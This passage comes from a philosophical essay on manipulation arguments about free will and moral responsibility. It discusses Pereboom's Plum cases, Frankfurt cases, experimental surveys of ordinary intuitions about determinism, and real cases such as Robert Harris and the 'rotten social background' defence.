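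The obvious difference is that somebody meant Plum to kill White. Thomas Reid, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, already held in 1788 that if another being causes someone's will to settle on an act, the decision is the other being's deed. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance and has the same effects. He thinks Plum would be no more responsible for the killing, even though nobody intended it.

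Other soft-liners look at what happens inside Plum. In an early version of the button case, the neuroscientists produced all his mental states, moment by moment. Several critics replied that this Plum was not an agent, and Demetriou concludes in *The Soft-line Solution* that the objection defeats every argument that relies on that type of manipulation. Fischer thinks that Plum doesn't own the way of reasoning that leads to the killing in the button case, but that he could own it and be responsible in the case where neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life.

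Pereboom changed the case in response. The neuroscientists now press the button once, and Plum does the rest of the thinking himself. Pereboom compares this to hearing that the home team has lost, which may put someone in a foul mood without making his reasoning any less his own. He also supposes that it takes 15 units of selfishness to guarantee the killing, and that the neuroscientists induce exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16, so he would not have killed White.

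The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suspected that people excuse this Plum because they assume the neuroscientists would have intervened more strongly if he had been a better man. Pereboom therefore adds that their equipment can't produce more than 15 units.

Buckareff argues that even the single press of the button leaves Plum without intentional agency. The argument relies on an example by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and decides to produce the matching movements. The man's arm rises as he intended, but only because somebody else chose to cooperate, so he doesn't control it. The comparison with Plum is questionable because Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes between the man's intention and his movement, whereas the people with the button act before Plum starts to deliberate and then leave him alone. Buckareff's objection also covers only the button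 case, so an incompatibilist could drop that case and begin with the program. In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser looks for a relevant difference in Diana's case as well, and rejects Mele's second premise.

McKenna, a compatibilist, thinks soft-liners can answer individual cases like these but will fail in the end. Whenever they name a condition that the manipulated agent doesn't meet, an incompatibilist can revise the case so that the agent does. To prevent this, soft-liners would need a reason why no manipulator could ever reproduce the causes of a free act, and McKenna sees none.

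### Starting from the other end

McKenna's own reply takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. In the ordinary case, Plum can feel remorse and resentment, had a normal moral education, and is as complicated as anyone we know. Someone undecided about determinism should treat it as an open question whether he is responsible. If no difference between the cases matters, the question should also be open in the button case. McKenna doesn't claim to show that Plum is responsible there. Since Pereboom is the one offering an argument, McKenna only needs to raise doubt about its first premise.

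Fischer treats Ernie similarly. Suppose an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie by accident despite using contraception. Fischer argues that this can't affect whether Ernie is responsible for what he does at thirty. It also wouldn't matter if they had wanted a child, or even a child who would one day perform this very act. Fischer thinks replacing the couple with Diana changes nothing either. He concludes that the debate is at a stalemate, because people tend to excuse Ernie if they begin with Diana but not if they begin with the couple, and nothing in the argument favours either starting point.

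Pereboom answers that someone who can't decide about the ordinary case may find the button case clearer and then reason from it, as people often do with analogies. McKenna grants that the button case carries some weight but weighs this against real changes that nobody chose. People's values change after a religious conversion, a bereavement or the birth of a child, and we still hold them responsible. In one example, a girl watches a parent die slowly during the early, brutal years of chemotherapy and grows up determined not to waste her life. She sees this past as a source of her freedom. Pereboom admits that such cases count against him. Mele objects that when people remain responsible after such changes, it is because they were able to accept or reject them, but McKenna thinks that some changes give people no such chance.

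The hard-line reply works well as a defence, because an argument whose first premise is in doubt can't refute compatibilism. But, as Fischer says of his own version, it does not give anyone a reason to be a compatibilist. Its supporters must also find it easier to accept that a man may deserve blame for the result of strangers tampering with his brain than to accept the incompatibilist's conclusion.

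### Ann and Beth

Another set of cases doesn't involve determinism. Mele describes Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values the work, and Beth, an equally gifted colleague who cares more about other things. One night, brainwashers secretly give Beth values just like Ann's. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) gives a version in which Beth wakes up with a surprising desire to study and skip a camping trip. She weighs her reasons, stays at home and offends her friends. Many people judge that her friends shouldn't blame her, though they would presumably blame someone who had always been that studious and let friends down in the same way.

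*Historicists* conclude that responsibility depends partly on how an agent came by her values. Mele defends a condition that excuses an agent when all of the following are true:

- For years her values ruled out even wanting to do this kind of thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Manipulators recently reversed them without her consent.
- As a result, either she can't bring herself to do otherwise, much as Luther couldn't recant, or she can, but only the implanted values contribute to that ability.

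The condition requires only that an agent lack a past of a certain kind, so an agent with no past at all can meet it. Mele allows that Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence fully formed, might be responsible for the first thing she does, if such a being is possible.

Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to have taken responsibility for the way of reasoning she acts from. She must see her choices as having effects in the world, regard herself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and have formed both beliefs in an appropriate way from her own evidence. Mele tests this with the case of Phil, who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief, and the next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would accept the theory's implication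 that he isn't responsible for this good deed because he didn't get the belief from his evidence.

*Structuralists* say that only an agent's present make-up matters to responsibility. Frankfurt held that if someone wholeheartedly endorses a desire, and it fits with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way." On this view Beth is as responsible as Ann. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* suggests that people resist this verdict because the brainwashers have plainly wronged Beth, and because we may wonder whether the woman who woke up is still Beth. Neither point shows that she isn't responsible for what she does now.

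Mele's strongest counterexample to structuralism is the case of an exceptionally kind woman who worked for years to become so. Manipulators give her a killer's values overnight, and she acts on them in the morning. If the new values don't fit with the rest of her mind, a structuralist might excuse her by Frankfurt's own requirement. But if the manipulators were thorough, she is wholehearted and well integrated, and a structuralist has to blame her. That conclusion is hard to believe, which is the best support for historicism.

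Small children are a harder case for historicists, because nobody chooses the values she starts with. McKenna suggests that a child's first values are a matter of luck whatever their source, and that the source doesn't affect her responsibility for her first moral acts. Mele disagrees, because if manipulators gave a kind little boy nasty values overnight, it would seem unfair to blame him for being cruel the next morning.

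Mele's condition covers fewer people than its reputation might suggest. It doesn't excuse Ernie, who never had other values to erase, or the colleague, who was brought up to take bribes. It would apply to a thoroughly corrupt clerk whom a hypnotist made honest last week, and it implies that she deserves no credit for refusing a bribe. So an agent's history can matter to responsibility without every upbringing being an excuse or a reason to withhold praise.

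### Jones and Black

Many of these writers are willing to set aside the question of whether Plum could have done otherwise because of Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Frankfurt argues against the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided, as it is stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020).

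In one of Frankfurt's cases, Jones has already decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He does it, but not because of the threat. He seems fully responsible, although no reasonable person would have defied the threat. A defender of the principle can reply that Jones could still have defied it and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the story. Black now wants Jones to perform the act and watches him closely. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would use hypnosis, a potion or direct control of his brain to make him decide to do it. Jones decides to do it on his own, and Black does nothing.

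Jones could not have done otherwise, but this fact played no part in what he did. He would have acted the same way if Black had never existed. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Similarly, if the contractor had been ready to hypnotize the colleague into taking the bribe but never needed to, the colleague could hardly cite the plan as an excuse.

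If Frankfurt is right that responsibility doesn't require alternatives, people could deserve blame even if the Consequence Argument is sound. *Responsibility and Control (1982)* points out that an incompatibilist can accept this, because blame could still be incompatible with determinism for another reason. But she then has to argue that determinism undermines sourcehood, and according to McKenna, manipulation cases are the only good way left to do that.

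*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes one of the two main objections, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, and Frankfurt suggests a twitch of the face. Jones could at least have produced a different sign, so he did have an alternative. But an involuntary twitch is a poor basis for responsibility, because Jones doesn't choose it.

Vihvelin's objection is more fundamental. She thinks that Black threatens to take away Jones's ability to choose otherwise but never does so, as Turyn (2021) explains in *Masked Abilities and Manipulation Arguments*. Like the fragility of the glass that would turn to steel just before the hammer landed, Jones's ability lasts as long as nothing tests it. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, also written from a compatibilist position, calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad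 argument that should not persuade anyone who starts from common sense. Vihvelin is probably right that Jones keeps his general ability. It is less clear that he had the option of choosing otherwise that afternoon, because any attempt to do so would have made Black intervene. The case against the principle is therefore good but not conclusive.

### Have Plum and Ernie lost an option?

In the stories as written, it is hard to find an option that the manipulators take away. Alan, who is terrified of spiders, backs away whatever reasons he has to pick one up. Plum, by contrast, would have spared White if Plum had got a pay rise. Nobody gave him an irresistible desire, and he would have left her alone if he had chosen to. Ernie is even better placed, since he has more self-control than most people. On the simple conditional analysis, both Plum and Ernie could have done otherwise.

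An incompatibilist will reply that the past and the laws left each of them only one possible future, which is equally true of Plum in the ordinary case, where there are no neuroscientists. If determinism removes options, it does so without any manipulation, and the argument for that claim is the Consequence Argument. Consistent with this, Pereboom accepts a version of Frankfurt's case and says that his view concerns the source of an act, not alternatives. He does think that a person has a duty to refrain only if she is able to refrain, but when he argues that determinism threatens duties too, he relies on the Consequence Argument and not on Plum.

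The fourth part of Mele's condition supports the same conclusion, because it excuses some agents who *are* able to do otherwise. Suppose also that Plum's action is not determined. The button makes the killing 90 per cent likely, but Plum could still have refrained, even with the past and the laws held fixed. He kills White. Many people would probably still hesitate to blame him as they would blame an ordinary murderer. If so, they are troubled by whether the decision was his own rather than by whether he could have decided otherwise.

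Van Inwagen's *direct argument* resembles the Consequence Argument but replaces "no one has a choice about" with "no one is responsible for". For example, if no one is responsible for a cobra biting John, or for the fact that he will die if it does, then no one is responsible for his death. McKenna objects that dying of snakebite isn't something John does, so the example is no evidence about responsibility for acts. McKenna thinks only manipulation cases could extend the argument's principle to acts. Here too, the cases would support a principle about responsibility, and a principle about choice, such as Beta, would still need its own defence.

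Turyn disagrees and thinks the cases differ in what Plum is able to do. On this view, the button masks Plum's rational abilities, as packing foam masks a glass's fragility, and nothing masks them in the ordinary case. This soft-line reply about options is persuasive for the early Plum, whose every thought came from the neuroscientists, but less so for the Plum who received 15 units, because a pay rise would have been enough to overcome the mask. Turyn, though, argues that Pereboom's newer cases have the same problem as the old ones. Even if Turyn is right, Plum's abilities depend on what is happening in his brain as he deliberates, so a fever with the same effect would also mask them.

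### The dictator's son

Susan Wolf's case of JoJo comes closer to being one in which the agent lacks an option. JoJo is the son of a brutal dictator who raised him to share his values. He now has people jailed or tortured on a whim, as his father did, and he approves of himself wholeheartedly. A structuralist like Frankfurt would seem to have to call him responsible. Wolf thinks he isn't, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong, and in this special sense she says he is not sane. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) answers the regress about self-creation by arguing that responsible people need to be sane but don't need to have made themselves.

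Wolf also defends an asymmetry between good and bad acts. On her view, responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so has this ability, and she deserves praise even if she could not have done anything else. Someone who does wrong deserves blame only if he was able to do right. The clerk can therefore deserve credit for refusing the envelope even if her character made it impossible to take it, but the colleague deserves blame only if he could have refused it for the right reasons.

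Plum can understand moral reasons and sometimes acts on them, an ability JoJo lacks. If JoJo really can't see what is wrong with torture, then he could have spared a prisoner out of boredom but not because torture is wrong. But his childhood matters here only because it produced this inability. An exact copy of him with no childhood would have the same inability and be equally blameless by Wolf's test.

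It is hard to tell a man who can't see that something is wrong from one who sees it and doesn't care. Wolf also relies on what people would ordinarily say about JoJo, and *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility (2010)* reports that experimental data do not seem to support her. Still, her test would give the colleague's lawyer a better argument than Plum's case does, because it would excuse his client without excusing every other official. The lawyer would have to show that his client couldn't understand why taking bribes is wrong, not just that he grew up among people who took them. The prosecutor could ask how the colleague reacted when another official sold the colleague's place in a queue. If he was indignant, and not merely annoyed at having to wait, he understood well enough why taking bribes is wrong.

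## Surveys of how people judge determined agents

Like Wolf in her discussion of JoJo, philosophers in this debate often appeal to what people would ordinarily say. Robert Kane writes that most people start out as incompatibilists and that philosophers have to talk them out of it, while William Lycan, a compatibilist, calls compatibilism the default position. Both sides were mostly reporting their own reactions and those of their students.

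In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) asked Florida State University undergraduates who hadn't yet studied free will to judge determined agents. The four researchers, two compatibilists and two incompatibilists, described determinism without using the word, because participants in earlier surveys had taken it to mean the absence of free will.

### The bank robber and the twins

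In the first story, scientists in the next century have discovered all the laws of nature and built a supercomputer that can deduce the future from them. It examines the state of the universe in 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, and deduces that he will rob a bank at 6:00 pm on January 26, 2195. The computer is always right, and Jeremy robs the bank. In other versions he saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. Most students thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers asked them to suppose it existed. Each student read one version and judged one thing: whether Jeremy acted of his own free will, whether he deserved blame or praise, or whether he could have chosen not to do what he did.

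The second story is closer to the clerk's. Fred and Barney are identical twins in a world where genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, who grows up to value money above all else, and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney, who grows up to value honesty above all else. Each man finds a wallet containing $1,000 when nobody else is around. After deliberating, Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it. Fred would have returned the wallet and Barney would have kept it if each had been adopted by the other's family.

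| Agent and act | Acted of his own free will | Deserves blame or praise | Could have done otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% (16 of 21) | 83% (15 of 18) | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% (15 of 22) | 89% (16 of 18) | 38% (8 of 21) |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% (15 of 19) | Not asked | 43% (6 of 14) |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% (26 of 34) | 60% (21 of 35) | 65% (20 of 31) |
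| Barney returns the wallet | 76% (26 of 34) | 64% (23 of 36) | 65% (20 of 31) |

These percentages are based on the counts in the paper's notes. The main text gives 76 per cent for the twins' ability to do otherwise, but in the notes 20 students said yes and 11 said no, which is 65 per cent.

Most of the students therefore thought an agent could be free and responsible even if earlier causes had settled what he would do. A smaller share of them blamed Fred than blamed Jeremy, which might mean a bad upbringing excuses people a little more than a prediction does. But only 35 students judged Fred and 18 judged Jeremy, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

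The students' answers about the child in the burning building distinguish whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise from whether the act was his own, two questions that people tend to conflate. Most students said that Jeremy saved the child of his own free will, and 89 per cent said that he deserved praise for it, yet 62 per cent said that he could not have chosen otherwise. Different students answered each question, but if the groups were alike, at least 51 per cent would have praised Jeremy for a choice they thought he could not have avoided (89 + 62 − 100 = 51). They seem to have thought that the act was his own even though he had lost the option of not saving the child, much as Frankfurt thinks about Jones.

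Nahmias and colleagues point out that this also fits Wolf's asymmetry, on which blame requires the ability to do otherwise and praise doesn't. Most students thought that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank. But most thought that he couldn't have chosen not to go jogging, and the asymmetry doesn't explain that answer because jogging is neither good nor bad. Perhaps people who want to blame Jeremy are more willing to say that he could have refrained. However, 14 students said this about the robbery and 8 said it about the rescue, in groups of only 21, so the difference may be mostly due to chance.

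In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) added a third story to answer the objection that students had noticed the prediction in the earlier stories but missed the determinism. In it, a universe repeatedly restarts from the same conditions with the same laws, and each time a woman called Jill decides to steal a necklace at the same moment. Of the students who read it, 66 per cent said she decided of her own free will and 77 per cent said it would be fair to blame her.

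### Abstract questions and particular crimes

Nichols and Knobe (2007) suspected that these stories got compatibilist answers because they described particular people, often doing something bad. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, they asked University of Utah undergraduates to imagine two universes. In Universe A, the past completely causes everything that happens. If John decides to have French fries at lunch, then, given the past, his decision had to happen. Universe B is the same except that the past doesn't completely cause human decisions, so if Mary decides to have French fries, she could have decided to have something else. More than 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

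The researchers then asked some of the students whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 per cent said Bill was fully morally responsible. In a shorter version, Bill stabs his family to death, and half of the students said he could be fully responsible.

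These answers conflict, because Bill can't be fully responsible in a universe where nobody can be. To find out whether emotion was the cause, the researchers kept the cases concrete and varied how upsetting they were. Sixty-four per cent of students said that a man in Universe A who stalks and rapes a stranger could be fully responsible, but only 23 per cent said so of a man there who cheats on his taxes. For the same two crimes in Universe B, the figures were 95 and 89 per cent, so the students didn't regard tax fraud as too minor to blame anyone for.

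Nichols and Knobe think the best explanation is that people hold an incompatibilist theory and that strong emotion keeps them from applying it. They also consider the opposite explanation, that people normally judge responsibility through emotional reactions and that the abstract question doesn't engage this ability. The tax cheat counts against the second explanation, because judging a tax cheat is an ordinary case of holding someone responsible. But the first explanation has trouble with Jeremy's jogging, which 79 per cent of the Florida students called free, because it's hard to see what emotion could have misled them. However, the jogging experiment asked about free will and the other asked about full moral responsibility, so the jogger doesn't clearly refute the first explanation.

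When the researchers described the conflict to 19 students and asked them to choose, 10 kept the view that nobody in Universe A is responsible and 9 kept the view that Bill is.

Another experiment came closer to what the colleague's lawyer might say in court. Students read about a genetic condition that leads people to do horrible things and can now be treated with a cheap pill. One group rated how responsible people with the condition were before the pill existed. Another group rated Bill, who had the condition at that time and killed his wife and children. The second group held Bill significantly more responsible than the first group held people with the condition in general. A lawyer might therefore get more sympathy by describing how such a childhood affects people in general than by describing what his client did.

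None of these questions was about whether Bill could have done otherwise. Participants had already been told that each decision in Universe A "has to happen the way that it does", which some compatibilists would reject as a description of determinism. Nichols and Knobe acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test a view that combines two claims: people are never responsible for what had to happen, and determinism doesn't mean that their acts had to happen.

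### The bypassing hypothesis

"It had to happen" can also suggest that it would have happened whatever the agent thought. If the clerk's beliefs, desires and decisions are bypassed in this way, her refusal doesn't depend on them, and she would have pushed the envelope back even if she had decided to keep it. Determinism doesn't imply this. In a deterministic world, her honesty can be one of the causes of her refusal, and a less honest clerk might have taken the money. In the 3:16 AM interview *questioning willusionism*, Nahmias distinguishes determinism from the claim that conscious mental states play no part in what people do, and says that most people rightly see that claim as a threat to free will.

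Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, attribute the conflicting results of earlier surveys to a misunderstanding of determinism. On their hypothesis, most people who say that determinism rules out free will or responsibility say so because they think it means that an agent's own thinking makes no difference to what the agent does. These people are right that such an agent wouldn't be free, but they are wrong about what determinism involves, so their answers don't show that they are incompatibilists.

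According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, studies have repeatedly found that people tend to say that what agents do in a determined world doesn't depend on their beliefs and values. It is less clear that this belief causes people to judge that those agents aren't free. Someone who first concludes that Bill isn't responsible may then find it natural to agree that his desires made no real difference. An incompatibilist might also agree because she thinks that desires settled by the past give an agent no control, which is a philosophical view rather than a confusion.

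Misunderstanding can produce compatibilist answers too. Some of the Florida students seem to have reasoned that because Jeremy was acting freely, the computer's world couldn't be fully deterministic. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check on the story, but such checks may miss some people who misunderstood it. In a comment on the blog in May 2025, Sam Murray reported that he, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis had found that participants tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* lists about as many papers finding that ordinary people are incompatibilists as papers finding that they are compatibilists, and Nadelhoffer is an author of papers in both groups.

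### What people object to in manipulation

People are much less divided about manipulation. In pilot studies by Nahmias and colleagues, almost all participants said that an agent was neither free nor responsible if someone had manipulated his brain to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. Pereboom would expect people to excuse a manipulated agent like Professor Plum, but he would also excuse Jeremy, and most of the Florida students did not.

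*What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) tested why people judge manipulated agents to be unfree. All 240 participants read that Bill, after thinking carefully, kills Mrs White and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. They also read about Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination who plans to raise an orphan to kill her. In one version, Dr Z takes Bill from the orphanage as an infant and carries out the plan. In the other, a different family adopts Bill at the last minute, and he comes to hate Mrs White by chance. Only 36 per cent agreed that the indoctrinated Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent for the other Bill. Participants were also less willing to say that the indoctrinated Bill was in control of whether he killed her. This was the question closest to asking what options he had.

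Participants then rated whether Bill had acted on corrupted information (for example, whether his upbringing had kept him ignorant of non-violent alternatives) and whether the killing went against who he was deep down. People who thought his mind was damaged in these ways tended to judge him unfree. In Sripada's statistical model, these ratings account for 82 per cent of the indoctrination's effect on judgements about freedom, and the remaining effect isn't statistically significant. Sripada concludes that people excuse Bill because they think manipulation has impaired him, as many compatibilists say, rather than because he isn't the ultimate source of what he did.

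Sripada's conclusion depends too much on how he measured damage. One statement about Bill's deep self was that he "killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to". An incompatibilist who thinks Bill's mind is undamaged could agree, because the statement comes close to saying that Dr Z was the source of the killing. It is also plainly false in the version where Dr Z never carries out his plan, so it would separate the two groups whatever people thought about damage. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Björnsson mentions other critics of Sripada's related work, some of whom object to his use of this kind of statistical model.

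Murray and Lombrozo (2016), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, varied the features of manipulation directly instead of asking people what they had inferred. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 American participants recruited online. In one story from the first experiment, a tourist on a Manhattan skyscraper wants to kill a man called Cedric, who is having breakfast below. The tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee, and the drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He jumps up on purpose, knocks over the table and kills Cedric. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

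The later experiments started with the pigeon and added one feature at a time until they reached the tourist. The table gives average ratings of the second agent (the businessman, in this story) on a 1-to-7 scale that combines responsibility, blame, free will and causation.

| Difference between the two versions | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full manipulation by a person, not the influence of an animal or object | 5.74 | 3.52 |
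| The first cause is a person who acts by accident, not an animal or object | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| The first person acts intentionally | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| The first person foresees what the second will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| The first person intends the second person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The first person also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The first person works on the second person's mind, not just his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

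The ratings in the second, third and fourth rows start lower because the second person in those stories doesn't intend to kill anyone. None of those three features made a significant difference to how people rated the second person. The manipulator's intentions lowered the ratings by about half a point or less, while interfering with how the second person formed his desires lowered them by 1.79 points. The interference lowered the average rating for free will alone from 5.23 to 2.78.

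Murray and Lombrozo also call this interference "bypassing", but it differs from the bypassing that people mistakenly read into determinism. The drugged businessman does act on a desire to kill, but the drug bypasses the way he would normally have come to have such a desire.

How an influence works on the agent's mind therefore matters more than what the manipulator intends. But intention still seems to matter when something has interfered with the mind. As Murray and Lombrozo report, Adam Feltz found in 2013 that people excused an agent less if a brain tumour had "manipulated" him than if a person had. Phillips and Shaw found in 2015 that people blamed workers less for attacking a village if the government had deliberately manipulated them into it than if it had influenced them unintentionally. Feltz's result suggests that many people would reject Pereboom's claim that Plum is no more responsible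 if a chance-made machine replaces the neuroscientists. Feltz also tested all four of Pereboom's cases and found that judgements of freedom and responsibility differed significantly across them. Pereboom can reply that these people couldn't defend the distinction they draw. That may be true, but then he can't cite their judgements to support treating the cases alike.

Fred's upbringing resembles Bill's in some ways, since the way other people treated him as a child gave him the values he acted on. Yet 76 per cent of participants said that Fred acted freely, while only 36 per cent said this of Bill, who was indoctrinated. The studies used different participants and very different crimes, so the exact size of the gap isn't very informative. But the difference suggests that people don't ordinarily think of a bad family as a manipulator, even if they know that it completely caused a man's values.

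### What a majority cannot settle

Fourteen of 21 students said that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank. Some may have meant only that he wouldn't have robbed it if he had wanted not to, which is consistent with the computer's prediction. Others may have meant that he could have refrained even with the same past and the same laws, which contradicts the story. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that some students were using the first, conditional sense, but we can't tell how many from answers to a yes-or-no question.

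Better questions could separate these meanings and help us decide what counts as an ordinary use of "can". But even if everyone used it in the second sense and said that Jeremy could have refrained, their agreement wouldn't give him another possible future. If everyone said that he couldn't have refrained, they might still be wrong about which facts to hold fixed. Nahmias and colleagues claim only that, other things being equal, a theory that fits common judgements has an advantage over one that requires people to revise them.

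Surveys can also show how easily a judgement changes. After two weeks of lessons on free will from Nahmias, a compatibilist, 83 per cent of another group of students said that Fred and Barney acted freely. This wasn't significantly different from the 76 per cent among students who hadn't taken the lessons, though about half of those who took them thought the lessons had influenced their answers. Replacing a general question with a story about a murderer had a much larger effect in Utah. A pattern that holds when the wording changes is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. These participants were American students and internet users, whose judgements may not be typical of people elsewhere.

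People's judgments of responsibility repeatedly depend on more than whether the agent had an alternative. In an experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley that Nichols and Knobe describe, kidnappers give a man a drug that makes it impossible for him to disobey and order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along than if he hadn't. But they rated his responsibility fairly low even when he had wanted to do it, apparently in part because he couldn't disobey.

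The colleague's lawyer cannot point to any such drug. He might learn from a survey how a jury would react to his client's childhood, but to show that this childhood left his client unable to refuse a bribe, he would need evidence about what people with similar histories have done.

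## Records of people: upbringing, illness and addiction

Courts, hospitals and long-term studies have documented many people whose dispositions had a known and damaging origin. Philosophers have paid most attention to Robert Harris, the murderer Gary Watson discusses in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987).

### Robert Harris

Agule's *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers* describes how Harris killed two teenagers in the summer of 1978. He and his brother wanted a car for a bank robbery, so they kidnapped John Mayeski and Michael Baker, who had stopped for food before a day's fishing, and made them drive to a remote canyon. Harris promised not to hurt the boys and sent them off on foot. Then he shot Mayeski in the back and the head, chased Baker into a bush and shot him four times. Afterwards he laughed about the killings, ate a hamburger the boys had bought and jeered at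 his brother for not eating too. The brothers robbed the bank before the police caught them. California executed Harris in 1992.

Harris's father drank and suspected his wife of being unfaithful. He attacked her while she was pregnant with Harris, who was born months early as a result. Later he beat the boy with a bamboo cane, and he would load his gun, threaten to shoot him and tell him to run. Harris's mother came to resent her son and abandoned him when he was 14. Harris had a learning disability and a speech problem, which his family couldn't afford to treat. He spent most of his early teens in youth facilities and prisons, where he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself.

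Watson uses the case to test P. F. Strawson's theory that we hold people responsible by being prone to attitudes such as resentment and indignation towards them. We suspend these attitudes towards small children and people with severe mental illness, perhaps because they wouldn't understand our moral demands. But as Holton explains in *Free Will XI*, this doesn't account for our response to Harris. Whether we can make moral demands of Harris depends on what he is like now, but hearing how he became that way changes how people feel about him.

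An incompatibilist might say that our anger softens because we come to see Harris's crimes as determined. Watson disagrees, partly because people don't stop blaming Harris altogether. He also thinks that when we read about Harris's childhood, we think "No wonder!" and not "It had to be!" Someone who thinks "No wonder!" finds the crimes less surprising but may still believe that Harris could have let the boys walk away. Holton asks whether incompatibilists could restate their point in terms of causation instead of determinism. They could, but a cause that doesn't suffice for an act doesn't exclude the alternatives, so the point would then be about sourcehood.

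Watson adds that people who learn about Harris's past may wonder whether they would have turned out like him, and so feel less entitled to condemn him. By contrast, *Lessons in the Making of a Demon*, a 1990 Los Angeles Times column written when California first seemed about to execute Harris, suggests that people find an execution easier to accept once they think of the condemned man as a monster unlike themselves. But our right to condemn Harris is a separate matter from his ability to stop, since we might lack the right even if he could easily have spared the boys.

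Agule thinks Harris was plausibly reasons-responsive, because he planned a complicated crime and tried to avoid capture. Unlike JoJo, the dictator's son, he also seems to have known that other people would think his acts deeply wrong. But a psychiatrist testified at sentencing that Harris had antisocial personality disorder, probably because of the way his parents treated him. In later proceedings, doctors offered evidence of brain damage, fetal alcohol syndrome and post-traumatic stress disorder. These conditions may have made it harder for him to refrain from his crimes, but a diagnosis doesn't establish that he couldn't. The record is also incomplete. At trial, his lawyers tried to blame his brother for the worst of the crimes and didn't argue that Harris was mentally incompetent.

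Harris's brother is a rough comparison. He had the same parents and took part in the kidnapping, but he dropped his rifle, and Harris picked it up and fired the last shot with it. Their childhoods differed, though. Their father never accepted Harris, and when their mother left, she took the other children with her.

Pete Wilson, the governor who refused Harris clemency, said he felt great compassion for "Robert Harris the child". Agule argues that blaming the man and sympathizing with the child are both fitting, and that we feel torn because the two reactions dispose us to treat him in conflicting ways. Our discomfort tends to persist even after we decide whether he was responsible, which suggests that it isn't only uncertainty about the answer. Agule assumes, without trying to prove it, that some people with histories like Harris's are at least partly responsible. Still, if this explanation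 is right, our mixed feelings are not evidence that Harris lacked the option of sparing the boys.

### The plea of a "rotten social background"

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Alexander* (1972) describes a shooting in a Washington, D.C., hamburger shop in June 1968. Early one morning, five white Marine lieutenants and a woman went into the shop, where three Black men were sitting at the counter. One of the white customers hurled a racial insult, and two of the three men, Gordon Alexander and Benjamin Murdock, drew guns. The shooting killed two Marines and seriously wounded another Marine and the woman. A jury convicted Murdock of two counts of second-degree murder and then had to decide, at a separate hearing, whether he had been insane.

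*Rotten Social Background* (Delgado 1985) describes Murdock's defence. Murdock had grown up poor in the Watts district of Los Angeles. His father had deserted the family, and he had learned from racist treatment to fear and hate white people. His lawyers argued that this childhood had led to an irresistible impulse to shoot. A psychiatrist testified that Murdock's control over his behaviour was impaired and traced this to his "rotten social background", but would not call him insane. The judge told the jurors to disregard the background and consider only whether Murdock's mental condition met the legal test for insanity. They found him sane, and he received a sentence of twenty years to life.

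Two of the three appeal judges upheld that instruction. The third, David Bazelon, dissented because he thought the testimony might have persuaded the jury that Murdock's self-control was too impaired for a conviction, even if he had no recognized illness. In a lecture published in 1976, Bazelon set two conditions for just punishment. Society must have treated the defendant in a way that entitles it to condemn him, and his mental, emotional and behavioural controls must have been intact at the time of the crime. Only the second condition concerns what the defendant was able to do, since a man whom society has treated abominably may still be able to refrain from drawing his gun. The evidence about Murdock's childhood was relevant to that condition only if it helped to show how much self-control he had that morning.

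Bazelon never worked out what to do with a defendant who succeeded with such a plea. He considered release, preventive detention and psychological reprogramming, and rejected all three.

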